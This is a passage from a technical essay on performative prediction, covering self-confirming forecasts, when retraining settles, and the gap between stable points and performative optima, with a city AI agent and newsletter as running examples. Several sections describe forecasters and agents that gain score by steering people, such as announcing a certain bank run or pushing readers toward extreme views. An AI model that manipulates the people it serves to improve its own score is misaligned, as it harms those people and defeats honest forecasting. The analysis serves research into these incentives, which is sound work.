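| S-shaped | 7%, 50% or 93% | 0% or 100% | 5% or 95% |

In the bandwagon case, the forecaster understates the candidate's support because this moves the vote slightly further from 50%, but the expected loss only falls from 0.2492 to 0.2490. The gain is much larger in the S-shaped case. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25, and an honest forecast of 93% has a loss of 0.066. Publishing 100% reduces the loss to 0.047, even though about 5% of voters still choose the other candidate. Under this score, the forecaster therefore wouldn't choose any of the three self-confirming forecasts.

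Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their formula, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes that the actual probability of a run. The expected squared-error loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an AI limited to these honest forecasts has no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank. If the AI can publish any forecast, it minimizes its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected loss is 0.054.

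Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly the public responds. But any such rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and it still favors either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast.

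With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response within such a limit. A survey that allows "approve", "disapprove" and "don't know" has three. In simulations with five outcomes and a standard quadratic rule, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The simulated responses were linear and randomly generated, so the result doesn't indicate how large the error would be with a real public.

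Retraining the forecaster repeatedly, treating the public's latest behavior as given each time, may work better. The forecaster can then settle only on a forecast that confirms itself. If there are several such forecasts, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one it reaches, and it doesn't select one for being easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues find that a prediction market of many small traders also ends up close to a self-confirming forecast.

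### Accurate on average

In the newspaper example, no single forecast came true, because every forecast above 50% led to 49% and every other forecast led to 51%. But suppose the forecaster tossed a coin before each of many such elections to choose between publishing 50% and 50.1%. The result would be too high for one forecast and too low for the other, so the errors would nearly cancel. The average result would be 50% and the average forecast 50.05%. This difference shrinks to zero as the higher forecast approaches 50%.

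Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, turns this idea into a general method that uses calibration as its standard. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Multicalibration also requires this within chosen groups, such as each district of the city. Formally, a test *c* assigns a weight to each case based on the person's characteristics and the forecast *p*. If *y* is the outcome, the average of *c* × (*y* − *p*) must be close to zero for every test in a chosen collection, so none of them can detect a systematic error.

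Perdomo uses algorithms that make forecasts one at a time, committing to a predictor (a rule that turns a person's characteristics into a forecast) before observing each outcome. One such algorithm, K29, gives more weight to past errors from cases that resemble the new one, and looks for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel. Its average error on each test shrinks toward zero even if an opponent chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast. A public that reacts to forecasts can't cause larger errors than this opponent could, even if its behavior changes abruptly.

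After *n* rounds there are *n* predictors, and the final forecaster picks one at random for each new person. Its expected error on any test is the average of theirs, which the algorithm has kept small. The proof assumes only that outcomes are bounded and depend only on the person's characteristics and the forecast. Simon showed that a correct forecast exists, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. Perdomo's method also finds calibrated forecasts from data, without knowing *R* beforehand.

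The method's computing time and data requirements grow at manageable rates, but the guarantee still takes a lot of data. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, his bound on the error is about 0.21 after 10,000 observations and 0.02 after a million. At 1,000 answers a week, the city's survey would take about 19 years to collect a million. The actual error may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

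Two other limits matter more for the city. Like the basic theory of performative prediction, the method doesn't cover residents whose response depends on earlier forecasts. Calibration is also a property of many forecasts together, so it is of little use to someone who cares about one election. In the newspaper example, each forecast still misses by about a point.

### A calibrated forecast with the worst score

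Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In Perdomo's example, the outcome is yes or no, and nothing distinguishes one person from another. The true probability of a yes is one percentage point higher than the published probability if the published one is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise, so no single forecast can match the true probability.

The forecaster publishes 50% half the time and a figure very slightly above 50% the other half. The outcome is yes 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one. Checking each forecast separately would reveal these one-point errors. A test that varies continuously with the forecast gives the two figures nearly equal weight, so the errors nearly cancel. By shrinking the gap between the figures, the forecaster can come as close as desired to perfect calibration on every such test.

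Perdomo judges the result by its performative risk, the expected loss on the outcomes that the published forecasts produce. Every outcome is 0 or 1 and every forecast is about 0.5, so the squared error is always about 0.25. That equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of it. Perdomo describes this as the highest risk possible, although always publishing 49% or 51% gives 0.2501, a negligible difference. A forecaster who always published 0% would have a risk of only 0.01, because 99% of outcomes would then be no. Always publishing 100% would do equally well.

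None of this shows up in the data the calibrated forecaster collects. About half the outcomes are yes, and no constant forecast beats 50% on that data. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts calibrated on suitable tests are at a stable point relative to a chosen set of alternatives. The improvement can be seen only by considering the outcomes a different forecast would have produced.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. But Oesterheld and colleagues treat any incentive to do something other than predict honestly as a safety problem, which seems more sensible for forecasts of public opinion. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster who publishes 0% gets a better score by making people nearly unanimous. A city that wants to know what its residents think has no reason to reward a forecaster for changing their opinions.

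## Where retraining on a changed public settles

An organization rarely works out in advance which forecast will confirm itself, and usually retrains instead. Retraining brought the city's forecast to 52. But when a public moved 1.5 points in the opposite direction for each point the forecast moved, each retraining made the forecast less accurate, even though a self-confirming forecast existed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out what determines whether retraining settles, for models with any number of parameters.

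### The distribution map and the stable point

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. θ is a single number for the city's forecast, and a list of weights for a formula that predicts each resident's approval from age, district and messages received. An observation *z* is what the survey records about one resident. The distribution map *D* maps each θ to *D*(θ), the probability distribution of observations once the model with parameters θ is in use. The organization usually doesn't know *D*, so it can only deploy a model and look at the data that follow.

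The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

*W*₁(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

*W*₁, on the left, is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of sand, *W*₁ would be the smallest average distance the grains would have to move to turn one heap into the other. The right side contains the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. In the city, a forecast 10 points higher raises the reading by 2.5 points, so ε is 0.25. Sensitivity ignores direction, so ε would also be 0.25 if the reading fell by 2.5 points instead. Where direction matters, "slope" means the signed number, here 0.25 or −0.25.

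The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's penalty on one observation, such as the squared error (*z* − θ)². Retraining replaces θ with *G*(θ), the model that has the lowest average loss on data drawn from *D*(θ). A stable point is a model θ\* that retraining leaves unchanged:

θ\* = *G*(θ\*) = arg min over θ of the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ\*).

In this formula θ varies but the data remain those produced under θ\*, so retraining ignores how people would react to the new model. With squared error, the best-fitting single number is the average, so the stable points of a forecast are the self-confirming forecasts whose existence Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved. A stable model isn't necessarily good for the people it affects, or even for the organization.

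### When retraining converges

Suppose the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that for any two models

‖*G*(θ) − *G*(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any start. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) state in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that after *t* rounds the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance. This rate is linear, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least the same proportion in every round.

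Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ. The average loss then has a single lowest point, and a small change in the data can't move that point far. Smoothness means that the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to θ, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in an observation, so a slightly different answer from one resident can't abruptly change the fit. Sensitivity rules out abrupt changes by the residents themselves. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are both 2, and the condition is that ε is less than 1.

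The proof is simplest with one parameter and no bounds on it. Let *g* and *g*′ be the models refitted to the data from two old models, θ and θ′. On the data from θ′, *g*′ minimizes the average loss, so the gradient there is zero. Switching to the data from θ moves observations by at most ε|θ − θ′| on average, so by smoothness the size of the gradient at *g*′ is now at most βε|θ − θ′|. Since *g* minimizes the new average loss, strong convexity implies that the size of the gradient at *g*′ is also at least γ|*g* − *g*′|. Hence γ|*g* − *g*′| ≤ βε|θ − θ′|, and dividing by γ gives the inequality above. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem they all converge to a single point.

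The theorem assumes that the organization observes everyone. If it instead surveys 1,000 people each week, sampling error enters each refit, and the public's response carries part of that error into later weeks. The table applies this to a city with approval near 50% that always publishes last week's reading.

| Size of the slope | Refits that bring an 8-point error below 0.1, without sampling error | Typical lasting error from sampling |
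|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 points |
| 0.6 | 9 | 2.0 points |
| 0.9 | 42 | 3.6 points |
| 1 or more | never | grows without limit |

So a loop can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be useless for a year. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for samples, but it requires ε to be below half the usual limit. The number of survey answers needed per round grows exponentially with the number of things recorded about each person.

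The limit γ/β is a worst case, so a loop may settle even when the response is stronger than that. The same researchers used credit records of 18,357 people to simulate a bank that repeatedly refits a default-risk model while loan applicants adjust their finances to look safer. With their settings, γ/β was below 0.03, and only the weakest response they tried, 0.01, met the condition. In a later version of the simulation with three groups of applicants, retraining still settled at a response strength of 25.

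### Loops that never settle

The simplest failure occurs when the public's response has a jump. Suppose θ is a forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No forecast matches its own outcome, so there is no stable point. A forecaster who publishes 1 observes 0, then publishes 0 and observes 1, and alternates between the two forecasts forever. The election in which a candidate's supporters relaxed as soon as newspapers put her ahead had the same structure, with a jump of two points.

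In another example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, retraining can miss a stable point however weakly people respond. The loss is β*z*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data are *z* = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ is positive, *z* is positive too, and retraining on that data picks the lowest value allowed, −1. That makes *z* negative, so the next retraining picks 1. Zero is stable, but for every positive ε, retraining from any other start alternates between 1 and −1.

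The city's agent could easily get into this loop. Let θ be 1 if all its messages are about potholes and −1 if all are about parks, and let *z* be how much more tired residents are of pothole messages than of park messages. An agent that gives its whole budget to whichever topic did better last week will switch topics every week, even if residents hardly tire at all. An even split would be stable. The linear loss describes choosing the better of two options, and many advertising systems do something closer to that than to estimating an average.

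The remaining failures come from a lack of smoothness or from too strong a response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that either one can keep retraining from converging, even if the other assumptions hold. With squared error, the response reaches the limit at a slope of −1 or 1. At −1 the forecast alternates between two values, and at 1 it can drift, for instance if the reading always comes out one point above the forecast.

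A stable point still exists when the public responds strongly, provided that the possible models form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is convex and continuous, and the map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large. When the forecast is a single number, a stable point is also easy to find. The city could publish 50%, check whether the reading came out above or below that, publish the midpoint of the remaining range, and repeat. Without sampling error, ten forecasts would locate a stable point to within a tenth of a percentage point.

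This shortcut doesn't extend to models with many parameters. The theorem requires ρ = εβ/γ to be below 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that researchers think is unlikely to have an efficient solution. This holds even for squared error and a public that responds linearly. They also prove that any method that works by refitting models to the data they produce needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. Both results concern the hardest cases, and a particular public may be much easier.

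### Calming an overshooting loop

Suppose the reading is 110 − 1.2θ, so 50 is stable but weekly refitting overshoots it. The city can shrink the swings by adding a penalty for large values of θ, which increases γ and so raises the limit γ/β. If it adds θ²/2 to the squared error, its refitted forecast is the reading divided by 1.5. The forecast then settles at 40.7%, but this produces a reading of 61.1%, 20 points above the forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization (the general name for such penalties) can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

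Moving only part of the way works better here. If the city publishes the midpoint between its last forecast and the new reading, a first forecast of 60 is followed by 49 and then 50.1. The stable point is still 50, because the forecast and the reading agree there, so their midpoint is also 50. Partial steps don't help when the slope is above 1, because each reading then lands on the same side of the stable point as the forecast but farther away. Smaller steps only slow the drift.

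The city could also use the overshoot to find the stable forecast. A forecast of 60 leads to a reading of 38, and a forecast of 38 leads to a reading of 64.4. The forecast fell by 22 points and the reading rose by 26.4, so the slope is −1.2, and the city can find the stable forecast by solving θ = 110 − 1.2θ. Sampling error would leave the estimated slope uncertain by about 0.1 either way. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves more generally that, for squared error and a response that is linear in the predictions, two consecutive updates identify the strength of the feedback and recover the stable point. Under the same conditions, suitably regularized retraining gets the relative sizes of the predictions right despite strong feedback, but it gets their overall scale wrong, as in the example with the penalty.

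### Two forecasters and one public

The city may not be the only one forecasting. Suppose a newspaper publishes its own approval forecast, and the reading depends on both:

*y* = *b* + *s*₁θ₁ + *s*₂θ₂.

Here θ₁ is the city's forecast, θ₂ is the newspaper's, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the slopes of the public's response to each. Let both slopes be −0.6 and *b* be 110. If the newspaper always publishes 50 and only the city refits, the city's forecast moves from 52 to 48.8, 50.7 and 49.6, and soon settles. The newspaper's forecast also settles if the city's stays fixed.

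Suppose both start at 52 and refit to the same reading every week. From then on they publish the same figure, so their effects add up to a slope of −1.2. The forecasts go to 47.6, 52.9, 46.5 and 54.1, with each miss 1.2 times the last. They reach the 100% limit in the eighteenth week and then alternate between 0% and 100%, though real residents would stop responding linearly long before then. Either forecaster alone, with a sensitivity of 0.6, would have passed the theorem's test and settled.

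Timing matters as much as strength here. If the two refit on alternate weeks, each correction accounts for the result of the other's last one. After eight weeks, both are within 0.3 points of 50, compared with the 8.6 points they would be off by if they refit at the same time.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate a condition by Narang and colleagues under which several learners settle. Each learner *i* has its own β, γ and ε, and the requirement is

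√(Σ(βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1.

The sensitivity εᵢ in this condition measures the response to all the models moving together. If both forecasts rise by one point, the pair moves a straight-line distance of √2 and the reading moves by 1.2, so each εᵢ is about 0.85. The square root is then 1.2, and the condition fails, as it should. For *n* identical forecasters who each have a slope of size *a*, the condition reduces to *na* < 1, so ten forecasters with slopes of 0.1 are at the limit. If residents have limited attention, though, a second forecast may halve the influence of the first and leave the total unchanged, so a new forecaster doesn't always add to the danger.

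Loops above the limit can become chaotic as well as swing back and forth. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study *n* learners who predict the same outcome, which moves against their predictions. Their example is hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. Each learner adjusts its model a little in every round, by an amount that depends on a learning rate. With small enough learning rates and some technical conditions, the learners converge exactly on the stable point. But for any fixed common learning rate, the system can be chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough. Chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and separating again.

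Piliouras and Yu's simulations follow a single weight with a stable value of 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, the weight moved erratically for all 100 rounds, even when the learners estimated their gradients from small samples. Their formula implies that at this learning rate 0.7 stops attracting nearby values once the combined influence passes about 8.5. Halving the learning rate raises this limit to about 18, but enough additional learners can always cancel out the benefit of a lower rate. A single learner with enough influence can also produce chaos. The public in the model follows a fixed rule, though someone who saw only the forecasts might conclude that it was fickle.

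Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this setting, with one shared population, from two others. In Narang and colleagues' version, each organization has its own population, which also reacts to the other organizations' models. In Li and colleagues' version, each population reacts only to its own organization, and the organizations want to agree on a single model. Two agents working for different cities would come close to Narang and colleagues' version if each city's residents also read the other city's announcements.

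### A public that remembers

The distribution map depends only on the current model and so leaves out history. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, which gives this week's data from last week's data and the current model:

*d*ₜ = Tr(*d*ₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Stability now concerns a pair. The data *d*\* must stay the same for as long as the model θ\* remains in use, and θ\* must be the best fit to *d*\*. The map is ε-jointly sensitive if the distance between two possible results is at most ε times the distance between the earlier data plus ε times the distance between the models. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable pair, again at a linear rate, if

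ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

For squared error, this means ε must be below one half, whereas any ε below 1 was enough for a public without memory. The condition is stricter because last week's data now affect the outcome both directly, through people's memory, and indirectly, through the model the organization fitted to them. In the paper's example, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast). If ε = 0.6, retraining without the memory term settles at 2.5. With the memory term, the forecast equals the last outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 1.2 × (last outcome), and the outcomes grow without limit.

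Memory can also steady a loop. In the earlier example of the overshooting public, the reading was 110 − 1.2θ. If only half of the residents respond each week and the others keep last week's opinions, the reading becomes half the old reading plus half of 110 − 1.2θ. Each weekly refit then multiplies the error by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the forecast quickly settles at 50. It settles even though the loop violates Brown and colleagues' worst-case condition, since ε is 0.6, because the slow residents weaken each week's reaction. The effect of memory therefore depends on whether it adds to people's reaction, as when residents grow more annoyed with every message, or delays it, as when residents rarely read the news.

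An organization could instead keep each model in place until people have finished reacting to it before refitting. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges, though their upper bound on the number of rounds is higher. They compared the approaches in the loan simulation mentioned above, where one group of applicants reacted to the current model, another to the previous one and a third to the one before that. Waiting for all three groups took fewer refits when applicants responded moderately, but it took more time overall. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest with constant refitting and 2.09% more with waiting. The researchers had conjectured that waiting would be fairer, but they found no clear advantage.

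Waiting also requires knowing how long people take to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic adjusts to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a new model rewards. If people react slowly and the organization can learn only from real deployments, finding a good model may take too long to be practical, and the researchers know of no solution.

### Stable on average

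Farina and Perdomo drop all conditions on how the public responds, but they prove a weaker form of stability. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever data it receives. They prove that if a learner uses such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has deployed, the mixture is approximately stable. This means that, on average over the data these models produce, no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss than the mixture. This result for whole models holds however strongly or abruptly the public responds, as did Perdomo's result on calibration with randomized forecasts.

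Under squared error, a forecaster gets this guarantee by refitting to all past data instead of only the latest. In the example with a jump at one half, the forecasts become 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half, whereas simple retraining kept alternating between 1 and 0. The outcomes still alternate, and each forecast is still wrong by about a half. Stability here means only that no fixed forecast would have done better on those outcomes. The gain is larger in the example of the city and the newspaper. If both publish the average of all readings so far, they go from 52 to 47.6, 50.2 and 50.1. But an average over two years of readings hardly moves when opinion changes for some other reason, such as a scandal.

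The guarantee extends to any number of learners, however strong their influence, if each uses a no-regret algorithm. It also extends to publics with any kind of memory, but then the comparison is with the best single model on the data that the learner's actual sequence of models produced. It doesn't account for how the public might have behaved differently if that single model had been in use from the start.

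Deployments are often scarcer than data. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of observations a day but be able to release only a few dozen new models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for convex losses that finds a stable mixture after roughly *d* log(1/δ) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and δ is the error allowed. The earlier approach needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/δ. The paper also shows that if ρ is at most 1 and the standard assumptions hold, the average of the models in the mixture is itself a stable model. The original theorem left out the case where ρ is exactly 1.

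### A language model and a real public

Suppose the city's agent is a language model that writes messages to residents, and each month the city trains it further on the results of the last messages. Most of the theorem's assumptions then fail. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so there may be many places where small adjustments stop helping. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that for such losses researchers have proved convergence only to approximately stationary solutions, where the average gradient on the model's own data is small. Other parameter values may fit the same data much better. Even Farina and Perdomo's method would help little, because the number of deployments it needs grows with the number of parameters, and a language model has billions.

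Sensitivity to parameters also describes residents poorly, because they see only messages, and two models with very different parameters may write the same ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version by Mofakhami and colleagues that measures changes in the model's outputs instead and requires convexity only in those outputs, which suits neural networks better. But an agent that chooses between two messages can switch all 200,000 residents from one to the other after a tiny change in its estimates, which is a jump however the change is measured. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice", since doctors and schools commonly act when a score crosses a cutoff. They cite Wisconsin's school risk scores as evidence of such a jump. This is hard to reconcile with the Max Planck researchers' account that the system there had no effect, though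 the general point about cutoffs doesn't depend on that case.

Whether the theorems apply also depends on the agent's objective. If its loss is the reading with a minus sign, θ doesn't appear in it. Every model then has the same loss on last month's fixed data, so retraining in the theorem's sense gives no reason to choose one over another. The theorems can apply to the part of such an agent that predicts how residents will respond, but not to its use of those predictions to raise approval. They also describe a learner that takes the latest data as given, whereas a language model may have learned from its training data that people tire of repeated messages, and may plan for it.

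Brown and colleagues say that an organization has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists or how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their results conditionally, to mean that retraining is sensible if people don't react too strongly to the model or its history. The city couldn't look up the answer either. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, and most experiments in the field add an invented response to existing data.

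The city can at least use the theory to diagnose its misses. If successive forecasts miss in opposite directions by growing amounts, the likely cause is overshooting, and smaller or staggered updates should help. If the misses grow in one direction, the public is probably amplifying the forecast, and smaller updates won't fix that. The city could also measure the slope by randomly raising or lowering its forecast by five points each week. If opinion is otherwise steady and residents forget each forecast by the next survey, 16 weeks would give the slope to within about 0.08, enough to tell 0.25 from 1. But for those four months, the city would have to publish forecasts it expected to be wrong.

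## Why a stable point may be bad, and why a maximizer leaves it

Once retraining has settled, the organization finds no reason in newly collected data to change its model. Another model might still do better, because people would have responded to it differently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

### The performative optimum

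Let *R*(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data people produce while model φ is in use. A model θ\* is stable if *R*(θ\*, θ) is lowest at θ = θ\*. A model's performative risk, *R*(θ, θ), is its average loss on the data people produce while that same model is in use. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Its risk can't be higher than a stable model's, since the stable model is one of the candidates.

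The best-scoring election forecasts were performative optima. In the bandwagon election, for example, the optimum was 45.0%, while the stable point, the self-confirming forecast, was 47.1%.

An organization can check whether its model is stable by refitting it to current data. Checking whether the model is optimal is harder, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, because the data generally don't show how people would respond to models the organization has never used.

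An optimum can also exist without a stable point. In the example with a jump at one half, no forecast was stable, but one half had the lowest performative risk. A forecaster who refitted to all past data also approached one half. Farina and Perdomo note that such refitting leads to the optimum in certain problems but not in general.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the city has two districts of equal size. The agent forecasts that a resident approves with probability 0.5 + θ in the north and 0.5 − θ in the south. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ in the north and 0.5 − μ − εθ in the south. The difference μ would exist without any forecast, and ε measures how strongly residents follow the forecast for their district.

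With squared error, the performative risk is

(θ − μ − εθ)² + ¼ − (μ + εθ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The left side adds the forecast's error to the unpredictability of individual residents, as in the election example. The forecast is stable when its error is zero, at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the whole expression is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

| | Stable point | Performative optimum |
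|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast approval in the north | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual approval in the north | 75% | 76.7% |
| Loss from forecast error | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Loss from unpredictability | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

At the optimum, the agent exaggerates the difference between the districts. Its forecasts are wrong by 6.7 points, but they push the districts further apart, which makes each resident's answer a little easier to guess. Citywide approval is 50% either way. If the agent refitted to the resulting data, it would move to 0.267, then 0.253, and finally back to 0.25. So the optimum isn't stable, and an agent stays there only if it accounts for how residents will respond to its next forecast.

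The stable point is worse here only by the agent's score, and only by about 2%.

### How far apart they can be

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that every stable point and every optimum lie within a distance of

2*L*_zε/γ

of each other. The theorem requires the distribution map to be ε-sensitive and the loss to be γ-strongly convex. The loss must also change by at most *L*_z for each unit of change in an observation. The response doesn't have to be weak enough for retraining to converge.

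The proof is short. Let *s* be a stable model and *o* an optimum, a distance *d* apart.

1. On the data from *s*, model *s* fits best, so strong convexity makes the loss of *o* higher by at least γ*d*²/2.
2. Moving from the data of *o* to the data of *s* raises the loss of *o* by at most *L*_zε*d*.
3. On its own data, *o* does at least as well as *s* does on its own.

Together these imply that γ*d*²/2 is at most *L*_zε*d*, and dividing by γ*d*/2 gives the bound.

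For the two districts, with forecasts kept between 0% and 100%, *L*_z is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083. The bound can be much looser. In the example where the reading was 39 plus a quarter of the forecast, it allows a distance of 32 points, although the stable and optimal forecasts are both 52. It is this loose because squared error changes quickly when errors are large, which makes *L*_z 128.

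### A newsletter that changes its readers

The difference can matter much more under a rating objective. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses the loss −βθ*z* + (γ/2)θ² to prove that the only stable point can also be the worst model available. When β = γ = 1, the agent's reward is θ*z* − θ²/2.

The formula can describe reader ratings of a city newsletter about whether to replace parking spaces with bus lanes. The newsletter's slant θ runs from −1 (strongly for parking) to 1 (strongly for bus lanes), and *z* is the public's average slant. Readers give higher ratings to a newsletter that leans their way, which is the term θ*z*, but they dislike strong slant in either direction, which is the term −θ²/2. After the public has read the newsletter for a while, the public's average slant becomes *z* = εθ.

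The best newsletter for readers whose average slant is *z* has θ = *z*. Publishing a newsletter with slant θ moves that average to εθ, so retraining replaces θ with εθ. Suppose ε is 0.7 and the newsletter starts at 0.8. Readers move to 0.56, and the rating is 0.128. These readers would give a slant of 0.56 a rating of 0.157, so the agent switches to it. The readers then move to 0.39, and the rating falls to 0.063. Each retraining improves the rating from current readers but lowers it once they respond, and with repeated retraining both the slant and the rating approach zero.

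A planner, meaning an agent that accounts for the readers' response, would substitute εθ for *z* and get a reward of (ε − ½)θ². With ε = 0.7 this is 0.2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0 and highest at the two extremes.

| Strength of influence, ε | Retraining ends at | A planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 0, the slant with the lowest rating | −1 or 1 |
| Above 1 | −1 or 1, unless it starts at exactly 0 | −1 or 1 |

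Every slant gets the same rating when ε is exactly 0.5, and every slant is stable when ε is exactly 1. When ε is above 1, the public ends up more slanted than the newsletter it reads, so each refit increases the newsletter's slant. With ε = 1.2, a newsletter that starts with a slant of 0.1 reaches the extreme after 13 refits.

The bound of 2ε on the distance between stable points and optima doesn't help here. The stable point becomes the worst choice exactly when ε exceeds 0.5, and the bound then exceeds 1, which is uninformative because every slant is within 1 of 0 anyway.

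In general, the two thresholds are γ/(2β) and γ/β. The higher one is the limit in the convergence theorem for retraining. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex below the lower one, provided that the data produced by an average of two models give no higher a loss than the average of the losses on the two models' separate data. Convexity matters to an agent that learns by trial because small changes that improve the score then lead toward the best model overall. For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the influence is. For instance, if the reading changes linearly with the forecast, the forecast's squared error is a convex function of the forecast whatever the slope.

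The newsletter example is extreme because the public has no view of its own. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* assumes that outcomes contain some part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Suppose residents already lean slightly toward bus lanes, so that *z* = 0.1 + 0.7θ. Retraining then settles at 0.33, where the rating is 0.056. This is no longer the worst slant, and it is on the same side as residents' own view, although more than three times as strong. A planner still goes to 1, where the rating is 0.3. The risk isn't convex in this case, so an agent that makes small trial changes from a slant of −0.3 would end at −1. Its rating there would be 0.1, and it would have reversed the public's original preference.

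The same paper allows some groups to respond more strongly than others. Suppose the city writes separate newsletters for two neighborhoods that both have an initial lean of 0.1. If ε is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, retraining settles at 0.125 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The city would conclude that the second neighborhood feels four times as strongly about bus lanes, when the neighborhoods differ only in how easily their residents are influenced.

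### Learning and steering

For any current model φ and any new model θ,

*R*(θ, θ) = *R*(φ, θ) + [*R*(θ, θ) − *R*(φ, θ)].

This is true by definition, but it separates learning, which reduces the first term, from steering, which reduces the bracket.

In the two districts, moving from the stable point to the optimum worsens the fit to current residents, which raises the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The residents' response then lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The initial setback is far larger for the newsletter. When ε is 0.7, changing its slant from 0 to 1 lowers its rating among current readers to −0.5, but the change in readers adds 0.7.

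Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call the two approaches ex-ante and ex-post optimization. A firm optimizes ex ante when it trains a model on historical data. It optimizes ex post when it chooses a model by the results of deploying it. It can do this with randomized experiments, A/B tests (trials that compare two versions on different users) or an explicit model of how people respond. Hardt and colleagues develop the mathematics for predictive accuracy but say the distinction applies to any objective.

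An agent can steer people without having any theory of them. If the newsletter runs with a slant of 0.1 for a few months, its rating rises from 0 to 0.002. At 0.2 the rating is 0.008, and an agent that keeps whatever does better will eventually reach the most extreme slant. One-day trials would measure readers before their views had changed, so from a slant of 0.8 they would favor 0.56, as retraining does. Longer trials give the city better evidence about lasting effects, but they also let the agent discover that changing its readers raises its rating.

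### When the score is the reading itself

Under a level objective, the loss is the negative of the reading, so every model has the same loss on fixed data. Every model is therefore stable, whether approval is 20% or 80%, so stability can't be used to predict where such an agent will end up.

The other results are uninformative here too. The loss has no curvature, so the bound on the distance between stable points and optima doesn't apply. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee does apply, but even an agent that picked its policies at random would always have zero regret and so satisfy it.

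The learning term in the decomposition is now constant, so the agent can gain only by steering. Steering in this formal sense includes road repairs as well as propaganda, because both change the data. Whether a particular change is legitimate is a separate question.

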